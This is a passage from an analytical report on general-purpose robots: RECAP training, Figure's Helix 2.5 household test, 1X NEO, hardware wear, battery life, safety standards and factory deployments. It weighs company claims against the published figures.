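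Software then marks each action as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage passes a threshold. The company usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was dependable but slow, only the top 10% counted. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that the operators choose good actions.

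Finally, the company retrains the policy on all the data, with a short line of text before each action that gives the action's mark. When the robot is at work, it always receives the line that marks an action as positive. Failures stay in the training data to add variety, and their marks distinguish them from the behaviour the company wants.

A small calculation shows why this improves the policy. Suppose the robot grips the portafilter straight in 30% of its practice runs and crookedly in 70%, and that the software marks 80% of the straight grips and 20% of the crooked ones as positive. The straight grips then make up

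(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

of all positive grips. A policy that reproduces the positive actions will grip straight 63% of the time instead of 30%. If the same rates held in another round of practice, it would reach 87%. But if no run and no correction ever included a straight grip, the robot would have nothing to reproduce. Amin and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of RECAP, which finds new approaches only through random variation in the policy and through people stepping in.

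### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a fixed robot with two arms, simple grippers and three cameras. The baseline was the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before any practice. A run that exceeded the time limit counted as a failure.

| Task | Time limit | Practice runs alone | Practice runs with corrections | Success rate after practice | Tasks per hour, against baseline |
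|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 600 | 0 | over 90% | up by half |
| Button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 | 287 | under 90% | more than doubled |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | over 90% | more than doubled |
| Factory boxes | 600 s | 1,200 | 720 | about 90% for folding and for labelling | doubled in the second round |

The robot practised on eleven kinds of laundry, and the button-up shirt was among the hardest. Failures fell by about half on that shirt and on espresso. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), reports that the success rate for espresso more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. A success rate that more than doubled to over 90% must have started below 50%, so failures would have fallen by a factor of five or more.

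The box robot completed fewer boxes per hour after its first round of practice than before it, and improved only after the second. In most of its remaining failures, it ran out of time, so making it faster should also make it more reliable.

The company also ran three long demonstrations. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home over more than two hours, and assembled and labelled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory. (The announcement has the espresso robot working from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which would be 18 hours.)

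These runs are good evidence that the robot can keep working, but weaker evidence that it seldom fails. At one attempt every 200 seconds, the espresso robot would make 234 attempts in 13 hours, and a robot that fails 5% of the time would spoil about 12 drinks and keep working. A robot that fails one time in ten has about a 0.2% chance of making 59 good boxes in a row, so the factory run probably included some attempts that the test would have counted as failures, perhaps boxes that took longer than ten minutes.

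A narrower experiment shows how much the results of practice depend on the people who label the runs. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so Amin and colleagues counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. They started every run from a position in which the old policy usually failed. After two rounds of 600 runs, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes the result to practice alone, with no human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected runs for the same experiment. In either case, the robot learned to produce the folds that were labelled as successes, so if labellers accept sloppy folds, practice will teach it to make sloppy folds more quickly.

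The evidence that practice improves reliability is strong, but how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning is less certain and, as Amin and colleagues say, varies with the task. On T-shirts and shorts, two standard ways of learning from the same practice data hardly improved on the baseline, and one of them produced much slower robots. In the later conference version of their paper, Amin and colleagues also trained a policy without the runs the robot had done alone. It did worse than the full RECAP method, so corrections were not enough in that test. None of these comparisons gave the baseline an equal amount of extra demonstrations. The *I3L* experiment did, but it tested corrections without reinforcement learning. The 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials that Lei and colleagues reported also came from reinforcement learning on real robots, which makes it unlikely that one company's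 results were a fluke.

### One general model against the specialists

RECAP produces a separate, specialised policy for each task. A company that wants one robot to make coffee and fold shirts would have to switch between policies or find a way to combine them.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) extends the idea of marking actions. Each training example can carry a quality score from 1 to 5, the length of the run, and a note on whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. People supply the scores and the mistake notes. When the robot is working, it receives the top score, "no mistake" and a run length near that of the fastest recorded runs.

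This one model matched the RECAP specialists on all four tasks in the table, and completed more tasks per hour on the hardest laundry task and the box task. On other jobs, including slicing a courgette, making a peanut butter sandwich and changing a bin bag, it came close to specialists that had learned from demonstrations. Those comparisons measured progress through the task, a more lenient standard than completing it.

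The general model still depended on practice, because its training data included the specialists' own practice runs. When Ai and colleagues left out all the runs that robots had done alone during testing, the model did worse on all four tasks, with the largest drop in tasks per hour. It also did worse without the scores and notes. The specialists had to practise first, but the general model learned from their runs and can also do other tasks, so the next company that wants robots to fold shirts may need much less practice.

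There are early signs that some skills carry over to jobs nobody recorded. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's own account, describes a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company found only two recordings of its own robots with an air fryer, and both showed a robot closing one. The robot did part of the job after some false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company used the spoken instructions to train the robot's planner so that the robot could do the job without coaching, and nobody had to steer the arms.

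In another test, the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry recordings. Its success rate equalled that of experienced operators folding with those arms for the first time. The transfer to new arms is impressive, but people's first attempts on an awkward machine are a low standard for daily work.

### What a new task still needs

Robots now need almost no teaching to make a passable first attempt at a task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports results on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. Given a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as input, with no further training, the robot succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. After ten small training updates on about 50 demonstrations, five minutes of recordings in total, the average was 83%. Fine-tuning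 usually takes tens of thousands of such updates. Generalist says skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning.

Getting from there to dependable work is slower. Generalist used about an hour of robot data per task for its earlier GEN-1 model, along with reinforcement learning and other refinements:

| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0, the previous model | Same type of model, without general training |
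|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |

The tasks differ from those in the GEN-1.5 test, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that robots fail about one time in six with five minutes of data, and that cutting this to one in a hundred takes an hour of data and considerably more engineering. Generalist says that some tasks it tried didn't reach a 99% success rate, and that others would need a higher rate than that to be useful.

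RECAP took more robot time. If no practice run exceeded its time limit, the espresso robot practised for at most 47 hours, the laundry robots for at most 102 hours on the varied clothes, and the box robots for at most 320 hours. Physical Intelligence spread the box practice over three robots, so each practised for at most about 13 eight-hour days. Someone had to reset the scenes and judge the runs, and in more than a third of the box runs an operator also stepped in to correct the robot. Each round of retraining took about 200 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip on average, or roughly a day on a server with eight of them, so people's time probably cost more than the computing. In March 2026 the company announced a form of practice for precise tasks that needs only a few hours of data.

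The company then has to test the improved policy. Each box may take up to ten minutes, so the 300 runs without a failure needed to support a claim of 99% reliability could take 50 hours.

Results from paying customers show that working robots can supply some of this data. Adding Ultra's recordings to the general training data increased the number of items its warehouse robots packed per hour, and Weave's recordings halved the number of interventions its robots needed. According to Physical Intelligence, both companies used models that it had adapted by standard fine-tuning on demonstrations, so their gains are evidence for training on data from the job itself, not for RECAP.

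Other companies can now do this work themselves. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which introduced the October trial service, describes companies using the same loop for very different jobs. Each company records people steering its robot and trains a model on those recordings. It then runs the model, looks at where the robot goes wrong and chooses its next recordings accordingly. The start-up Almond repeated this loop for four days to get its two-armed robot to remove rough edges from spacers, which are parts of the robot itself. Another user, Actor, has a wheel loader that scoops material into a dump truck with nobody in the cab.

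Four days is short by the standards of industrial automation, but the announcement gives no success rates, so it is unclear how dependable Almond's robot was by the end. Most of the robots shown ran their policies on remote computers over the internet, and some had connection problems, which practice can't fix. Each company also had to choose the job, build or buy the robot, decide what counted as success and review the failures. A household can't spread that effort over thousands of similar jobs, so it would have to rely on a general model that had already practised elsewhere.

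## Household chores in unfamiliar homes

A household robot has to work in homes it wasn't trained in, and nobody will rearrange a living room for it the way engineers arrange a factory. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese report on a household test by the robot maker Figure, lists what changes between homes: bed height, towel fabric, where toys end up and how much floor space is left for the robot's feet. If engineers had to collect data and retrain the robot in every home, no company could sell it as a finished product.

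Many household objects are also awkward to handle. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel has no fixed shape for a robot to memorise and no single correct place to grip, and that a slight slip of a finger can bunch the fabric. Food is difficult too, because a ripe tomato and a hard one look much alike but need different grips.

People and pets move things while the robot is working. If a child takes a toy off the sofa while the robot is reaching for it, the gripper may close on nothing. Homes also have no engineer on hand. In the motor factory that Kim and colleagues studied, a worker came past every 12 to 15 minutes, and routine inspection caught the two loose cables. At home the owner has to do these checks, which takes up some of the time the robot is meant to save.

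### π0.5 in new homes

When Physical Intelligence published π0.5 in April 2025, it called generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Generalisation here means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. According to *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, an online explainer of the model, the company tested π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data, on jobs such as cleaning a kitchen and making a bed. Earlier models almost never succeeded in a kitchen they had not seen before.

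Physical Intelligence also trained versions of the model with part of the data left out, to find out which part made the difference:

| Data left out | Success on familiar kinds of task | Instructions followed on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Pictures and text from the web | 82% | 80% |
| Recordings from other types of robot | 67% | 67% |
| Recordings from many other homes | 57% | 33% |

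The recordings from other homes mattered most, even though they came from stationary robots and the test used mobile ones. At least part of the benefit must therefore have come from the variety of rooms and objects. Three homes are too few to estimate how often π0.5 would succeed in other homes.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran a much larger test in 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, collected no data in any of them, and sent in its Figure 03 humanoid with a new model, Helix 2.5. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced the results on 17 September along with four hours of video.

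The robot had three chores and 140 attempts at each. Before every attempt, staff scattered toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels any old way or messed up the bedding. The robot used the sofas, beds and tables that it found in each home. Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding, after checking with an AI model and then by eye that none had appeared in its training data for the chores. A partly finished chore earned no credit. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, gives the criteria and the counts:

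| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Same model without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
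| All | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Tidying has the lowest score but also the most steps. If success with each toy were independent, a 40% chance of clearing all 14 toys would mean a success rate of about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives 89% per towel and, counting two pillows and two sides of the duvet, 91% per piece of bedding. So the robot handles single objects fairly well, and much of the failure comes from having to handle many in a row.

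Figure calls this result "zero-shot" in the sense that the robot had no training in these homes or with these objects. Figure had trained it on all three chores with demonstrations from other places, and had fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each chore. Each version stayed the same in all 30 homes. A robot doing all three chores in one household would need to switch between the three versions, and clearing the table would need a fourth, trained on its own demonstrations.

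Helix 2.5 was pretrained on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour. To measure what that contributed, Figure fine-tuned a second model in the same way on the same demonstrations, but started it from random weights. That model completed 35 of the 420 chores. (Figure's text gives this as 9%, but its chart shows 8%.) The gap between 35 and Helix 2.5's 237 is far too large to be luck, and 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind. However, random weights are a low baseline. Many VLAs, including Helix 02, start from a model already trained on images and text, and a comparison with one of those would better show what Index adds.

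None of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data, so the model can't have been pretrained mostly on towels and toys. But even a small share of Index can be many hours of recordings. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate it gains some 50,000 hours a day, and 1.90% of one day's recordings is more than 900 hours. By comparison, the test robots themselves supplied only about 400 hours of π0.5's training data. For *RDT2*, another 2026 model meant to work in new homes, people recorded over 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device. Index would gain 10,000 hours in under five hours.

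智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the robot took over five minutes to fold four towels. At that pace, the 87 successful towel attempts alone would take more than seven hours, so the video can't show every attempt at normal speed. Tidying a room took about a minute and a half, with a person handing over the basket. When the robot missed the last toy, it tried again from another angle. 极客公园's reporter thought the 30 homes looked like well-lit show flats. Figure had rented them for the test, so the robot probably never had to work around young children or pets.

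### The scaling claim and its critics

Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of training data and how well a model performs. It trained four models of the same size on one, two, four and eight portions of Index data, and kept their later training the same. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Figure used the three models trained on less data to forecast the error of the fourth, and the forecast was off by 0.54% of the total change in error across the range.

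That forecast is accurate, but it covers only one doubling, and prediction error is a poor measure of whether robots finish chores. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, the error in use rose while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. The published comparison of finished chores has only two points, one without Index and one with it, which is too few to estimate how much data would raise 56% to 90%. Figure is still betting heavily on the curve, with an initial commitment of $3.5 billion for computing, though it acknowledges that the general problem of humanoid robots remains unsolved.

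Two people from rival companies objected almost at once. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work equals generalisation plus reliability, and pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, argued that the numbers prove that imitation learning can't generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

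Few systems of any kind would meet Ensslen's very strict standard. Figure's comparison with its older model also fits Zhao's objection better. Figure had trained a Helix 02 policy to do the same work, using data from the place where it was tested. That policy succeeded about as often as Helix 2.5 did in 30 unfamiliar homes, and it needed twice as much task data. If unfamiliar surroundings were the main cause of failure, the policy tested in a familiar place should have done clearly better. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Running Helix 2.5 in a house where Figure had collected data would be a cleaner test.

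Zhao's company reports that its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, a much higher success rate than Figure's 62%. Each ACT-2 attempt was one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in a basket. Figure's rate works out to about 89% per towel, so ACT-2 still looks considerably more reliable, although the garments, robots and surroundings may explain some of the difference.

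According to 极客公园, GPT-6 has also raised expectations. A language model controlling a robot can try something, see that it failed and change its approach, while a VLA in an unfamiliar situation may keep repeating the same movement. Helix 2.5 did correct itself to some extent, stepping back and changing its stance when it was badly placed, and sometimes walking round to the other side of the bed to continue.

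### NEO, a home robot on order

1X has been taking orders for NEO, its $20,000 humanoid home robot, since before Figure's test, and promised to ship the first orders in 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November and noted that the chief executive had promised robots in homes by the end of the year.

Some of 1X's staff already had part of a NEO robot. In a video from the company's chief designer, a detached NEO head, rejected for a factory defect, sits above some books and starts a film on the television when asked. Koetsier suggests that the head could be at least as useful as the hands and feet. That is plausible, since choosing a film doesn't require handling objects.

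The Robot Report mentions only modest tasks that NEO should do alone from the first day, such as opening the door to guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. 1X's website also shows the robot vacuuming, folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher, but OODAloop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that the company had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. In a press release, 1X said that its world model now lets NEO generate and carry out actions in countless situations, but carrying out an action in a new situation is much easier than finishing a chore there.

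If the NEO robot hasn't learned a chore, its owner can book a 1X operator to do it by remote control. 1X also gets a recording to train on.

The owner uses an app to set the hours when operators may take control. This protects the household's privacy, but a robot that got stuck outside those hours would have to wait for help.

1X also promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video, though this would not hide other private details, such as post on the kitchen table. Owners can mark rooms as no-go zones, which The Robot Report describes as places where the robot will never go, and Ynetnews' *NEO* as places it may not enter under remote control. NEO could not make the bed in a no-go bedroom under the first account, and under the second it could do so only if it had learned to make the bed on its own.

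According to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*, early buyers have to accept both remote control and data collection in their homes. Børnich, 1X's chief executive, says in Ynetnews, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product". Training on recordings from working robots did improve the robots at Weave and Ultra, which supports his argument. But a home robot records the inside of the customer's house, which is more private than the shirts recorded in a laundromat.

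Independent tests of NEO are few. Particle.news describes demonstrations for the Wall Street Journal and others as slow, error-prone and often remotely controlled. These demonstrations took place around the time pre-orders opened, and robots have improved a lot since, so they are weak evidence about the machine customers will get. In July 2026, 1X demonstrated new hands that could screw in a light bulb, assemble Lego and pick grapes. Citing a WIRED interview, 钟 (2026) reports in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or steered them live. The same month, Vargas (2026) concluded in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's impressive hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. A remote operator also steered the Tau housekeeper that pleased its customer in San Francisco.

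### Three chores a day

If a household asked a robot running Helix 2.5 to tidy the living room, fold four towels and make a bed every day, the robot would finish an average of 1.7 of the three chores a day at the success rates in Figure's test. If the chores succeed or fail independently, it would finish all three on about one day in six and none on about one day in thirteen. Over a week, about nine of the 21 chores would fail.

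Some of those failures would hardly matter, because if the robot leaves one toy under the sofa, the owner can pick it up in a few seconds. But the failures also include any attempts in which a person had to step in for safety, and a family can't leave a robot working unattended if it needs that even once a week. The number of safety interventions among the nine failures therefore matters more to the family than the total.

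To fail only once a week, the robot would need a success rate of about 95%. For tidying 14 toys, that requires about 99.6% per toy, which means cutting its current errors per toy by a factor of about 17. Having the robot retry would be easier, but one more attempt at each failed chore would probably raise the overall success rate from 56% to at most 80%, because some failures, such as those caused by a duvet that is too heavy for the robot, would happen again.

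Robot vacuums already run unsupervised in ordinary homes because they don't have to grip anything and their mistakes usually do little harm. Almost any route across the floor picks up some dirt, and the robot can clean a missed patch the next day. If it gets caught on a cable, it stops, usually without breaking anything. Dishwashers and washing machines avoid the differences between homes by working inside a closed box that is the same in every house.

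Household machines like dishwashers leave people with the chores that involve handling many different objects, such as loading plates and folding shirts. General-purpose robots are starting with these chores, so it isn't surprising that they fail far more often than dishwashers do.

Humanoids and robot vacuums could complement each other. A robot vacuum needs a clear floor, but clearing toys was the chore Helix 2.5 did worst. It would leave the job unfinished in six attempts out of ten, possibly with a toy still in the vacuum's path. Having a humanoid vacuum, as 1X's website shows NEO doing, makes less sense when a machine that costs a few hundred dollars can already do it without an operator.

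## Wear, battery life and physical safety

Even a robot that could do every household chore would wear out, run down its battery and weigh enough to injure someone. Better control policies can reduce these problems, for instance by making the robot grip more gently, but can't eliminate them. Most of the evidence comes from factories and warehouses, where humanoids have worked the longest hours.

### Which parts fail first

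Figure 02 humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant for more than 1,250 hours. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the forearm was the most common point of hardware failure. The forearm had to move in three directions, so its parts were close together and hard to cool. It also held a circuit board that relayed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, and cables that flexed as the robot moved. Heat ages electronics, and repeated bending eventually cracks the copper strands in a cable.

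Figure removed both the board and the moving cables from its next model, Figure 03. Each wrist's motor controller now communicates directly with the main computer, which leaves fewer parts to fail. Figure calls the hardware failures at BMW "minimal" but gives no count, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Hands are vulnerable for similar reasons. A five-fingered hand needs many small joints, with motors, gears or tendons thin enough to fit, and it gets hit when the robot misjudges a grasp. Simpler hands have fewer parts that can break, and a paddle is enough to handle many boxes. Agility's new humanoid, Digit 5, can use a paddle, a pincher, a claw or a five-fingered hand, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

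Gearboxes wear out more gradually. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so most robot joints use gears to trade speed for force. Many robots have strain-wave gears, in which a thin steel ring flexes slightly with every turn of the motor. Engineers usually estimate that the life of the bearing inside falls with the cube of the load, so a bearing that lasts 7,000 hours at its rated load would last under 900 at twice that load. Walking strains gears because every step is a small impact, and Figure estimates that its robots took more than 1.2 million steps at BMW. For Digit 5, Agility developed its own cycloidal drives, which spread the load over many points of contact and withstand shocks better.

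Conventional industrial arms last far longer. Universal Robots, which makes light arms for use near people, states a working life of 35,000 hours. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, assumes 12 years of service when it estimates how many industrial robots are in use. Figure's whole BMW deployment adds up to less than 4% of those 35,000 hours, and a robot working 20 hours a day would exceed the deployment's total in nine weeks. Even if nothing had broken, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that the average time between breakdowns is at least about 420 hours.

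Fixed industrial arms are easier to make durable than humanoids. The floor carries their weight, so engineers can give them thick gears and large motors. They also repeat a known movement with a known load, so their wear is predictable and the plant can schedule maintenance. A humanoid has to carry its own gears, and a heavier gear in the wrist puts more load on the elbow, shoulder and legs.

Worn joints also make a robot less accurate before they fail. Half a degree of slack in the shoulder shifts the hand by about six millimetres when the hand is 70 centimetres from the joint, and the BMW job allowed an error of only five. A policy can correct some of this error using its camera images, and Figure built calibration tools to keep its robots consistent with one another.

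A robot's availability depends on how long repairs take as well as how often it breaks down. A robot that breaks down every 500 hours and waits two days for a technician is available 91% of the time. If staff on site can replace the faulty part in an hour, availability is 99.8%. Boston Dynamics (2026) takes this approach with its humanoid Atlas, which has modular parts that customers can learn to replace.

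Few humanoids have been around long enough to wear out. Figure introduced Figure 02 in 2024 and was scrapping the robots by September 2026. According to Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), maintaining them no longer made sense as the Figure 03 fleet grew. The company had robots jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry because dismantling each one would have taken its engineers long enough to delay the next model. For now, a humanoid may become obsolete before its gears wear out, which leaves a buyer less time to recover its price.

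### Hours of work per charge

A robot's running time is its battery capacity divided by the average power it draws. A robot that draws 500 watts needs two kilowatt-hours for four hours of work, or roughly ten kilograms of lithium-ion cells. A bigger battery adds weight, and a legged robot uses more power to carry it.

Heavy work also shortens running time. Boston Dynamics rates Atlas at four hours per battery in normal use and two hours with heavy lifting. Atlas can change its own battery in three minutes, and an empty one takes an hour and a half to recharge. Agility has chosen fast charging instead, and says Digit 5 will run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, a ratio of ten to one. The ratio for Digit 4, the current model, is two to one, according to IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026).

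These figures set an upper limit on utilisation, the share of available hours in which a robot does useful work:

| Robot | Work per charge | Pause | Most hours of work in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | two minutes per minute of charging | charging | 16.0 |
| Digit 5 (planned) | 90 minutes | 9-minute charge | 21.8 |
| Atlas, normal use | 4 hours | 3-minute battery swap | 23.7 |
| Atlas, heavy lifting | 2 hours | 3-minute battery swap | 23.4 |
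| Atlas, heavy lifting, no spare battery | 2 hours | 1.5-hour charge | 13.7 |

A robot's running time per charge is a poor guide to how long it can work in a day. In 2025 Agility Robotics advertised up to four hours per charge for the Digit of the time. Digit 5 is planned to run for only 90 minutes per charge, yet it should work nearly six hours more per day than Digit 4. Digit 4 cannot work the twenty-hour day that Rivière and Denain count on to make up for slow robots. At a third of human speed, it would do only about five hours of human work a day. Staffing one post around the clock takes, on average, 1.5 Digit 4s or 1.1 Digit 5s.

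Agility's target for Digit 5 is more than 20 productive hours a day. To reach 20, the robot can lose no more than about seven minutes in every 90 to walking to the charger, docking and other delays. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reported in August that the first units would reach customers in December 2026. By October, Agility expected early trials in the first half of 2027.

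With fast charging, Digit 5 would charge 14 or 15 times a day, or about 5,300 times a year if it worked every day. Many lithium-ion batteries lose a noticeable part of their capacity within one or two thousand full charges, which Digit 5 would reach in two to five months. The supplier, Nyobolt, says its cells have a long cycle life, but the October announcement gave neither a number of cycles nor the battery's capacity. The charger also has to supply about ten times the power the robot uses. For a robot averaging 500 watts, that is five kilowatts, more than an ordinary household socket can deliver.

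A charged robot may still have to wait for other machines. At the car-parts maker Schaeffler, a Digit robot loads parts into an industrial washer. Agility's chief business officer told Humanoid Daily that the robot can deliver parts faster than the washer can process them.

### Why a walking robot can't simply switch off

When a conventional robot arm loses power, brakes lock its joints and hold it in place. A two-legged humanoid that loses power in mid-step falls, and locking its joints wouldn't prevent the fall, because a rigid body topples when its weight isn't balanced over its supporting foot.

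Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that by the third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if communication with it failed, which created a new danger. Later Digits carry a separate onboard safety computer that can intervene when the main software makes an error. They also perform a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to rest under control before cutting its power.

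A robot needs a working battery, motors and balance sensors to make a controlled stop, which takes a second or two. If a leg motor fails, the robot may fall anyway. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and can carry another 22.7. Because a robot this heavy could fall, Agility keeps its working Digits behind barriers.

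Without a barrier, the robot has to reach a safe position before a person comes within range. A common safety formula gives the distance at which it must start to react:

S = v × t + C

To stop in time, a robot must start reacting when a person is at least vt + C away. Here v is the person's walking speed, which safety engineers usually take as 1.6 metres per second, t is the time the robot needs to detect the person and stop, and C allows for how far the robot can reach or fall. Digit 5 can reach about 2.2 metres, so if it needed two seconds to detect someone and sit down, it would have to start when the person was 1.6 × 2 + 2.2 = 5.4 metres away. Halving that time would cut the distance to 3.8 metres. The distance is greater if the robot is walking towards the person.

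Each way of keeping people safe reduces the work a robot can do. A fence lets the robot work at full speed, but only inside it, and someone has to stop the robot and go in to clear a jam. Fences also take up space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If Diez meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

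A robot without a fence loses time whenever somebody passes. Boston Dynamics says that Atlas pauses when a person comes within a certain radius, until they have passed. If 30 people walk past every hour and each stops the robot for 15 seconds, it loses seven and a half minutes an hour, or an eighth of its working time. That is more than Digit 5 should lose to charging. The motor-wiring station that Kim and colleagues studied lost output in the same way.

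The robot must also detect people reliably. Digit 5 will use AI software and new sensors for this. By the 3/n rule, the system would have to go 300,000 approaches without missing a person to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 100,000. Agility is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions, and argues that makers should measure how well such systems perform and keep monitoring them after installation.

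### Which rules apply

Four sets of rules matter most. The ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, while the EU regulation is law.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, 2025 edition | Industrial robots and the installations they work in | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal-care robots, such as a robot that fetches things at home | 2014 edition published; revision unpublished in April 2026 |
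| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes guidance on robots that share space with people, such as limits on how hard an arm may press against someone, but it doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around. In its proposal for the new standard, ISO noted that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude machines that balance actively and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. So none of the three standards fully covers a humanoid in a warehouse.

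ISO 25785-1 should fill that gap. Work on it began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component maker that sits on the working group. The group has to decide how to make a machine safe when it can lose its balance. When ISO listed the text as a committee draft, it still needed a wider vote by national standards bodies and final approval, so publication by the end of 2026 would have been unusually quick. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in March 2026, to adopt it as a European standard too.

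Even when finished, this standard will apply only to industrial environments. Home robots come under ISO 13482, and its draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), extends it to service robots in homes and businesses.

The Machinery Regulation will affect anyone who sells humanoids in Europe, where Agility plans to expand early in 2027. A machine that follows a European standard officially listed by the EU is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. No such standard exists yet for balancing robots, so their makers must build their own safety cases. The regulation also requires an outside assessment of safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a person detector that stops learning before sale. Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, let a supervisor remotely receive information and stop them. A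 company could probably meet this requirement with staff on call rather than someone watching each robot continuously.

### What may work beside people

Fixed arms such as Universal Robots' have worked beside people for years, usually at limited speed and force. Legged humanoids are at a much earlier stage. Boston Dynamics sells Atlas for use without fences, relying on the robot to pause when someone approaches. Agility describes Digit 5's "cooperative safety" as sharing a space with people at a safe distance, which doesn't include working side by side. In November 2026 cooperative safety was still a development goal, and general sales of Digit 5 were due at the end of 2027.

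Some of the infrastructure for approval is in place. NVIDIA, whose computers will run Digit 5's person detection, has an inspection laboratory accredited by the American body ANAB to assess AI systems in robots. The accreditation confirms that the laboratory is competent and impartial, but it is not an approval of any robot.

Agility plans to move from factories to hospitals and shops, and only later to homes, because the public is less predictable than trained staff and the company will need more evidence of safety. 1X is going straight into homes with NEO. NEO's light body makes a fall less dangerous but doesn't reduce the danger from a dropped knife or a pan of hot oil, so its safety in a kitchen will depend on its control policy as well as its weight.

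## Robots at work in factories and warehouses

General-purpose robots have worked their longest hours in factories and warehouses, where an employer can pick a suitable job, prepare the workstation, put up a fence and keep a technician nearby. The table lists eight of the best-documented cases, the last of which was a demonstration rather than a job for a customer.

| Robot and place | Task | Duration | Speed | Success rate | Human help |
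|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW, Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal for welding | over 1,250 hours | 84 s per cycle (target) | over 99% (target) | none per shift (target) |
| Digit, GXO warehouse | Moving totes | about 12 months | over 100,000 totes in total | not published | not published |
| Digit, Schaeffler, South Carolina | Carrying baskets of parts | two 4-hour shifts a day | about 1 minute per trip | not published | supervisor on site |
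| HMND 01, Siemens | Moving totes | over 8 hours | 60 totes an hour | over 90% | not published |
| Xiaomi humanoids, Xiaomi car plant | Fitting nuts | 3 hours | 76 s per cycle | 90.2% | not published |
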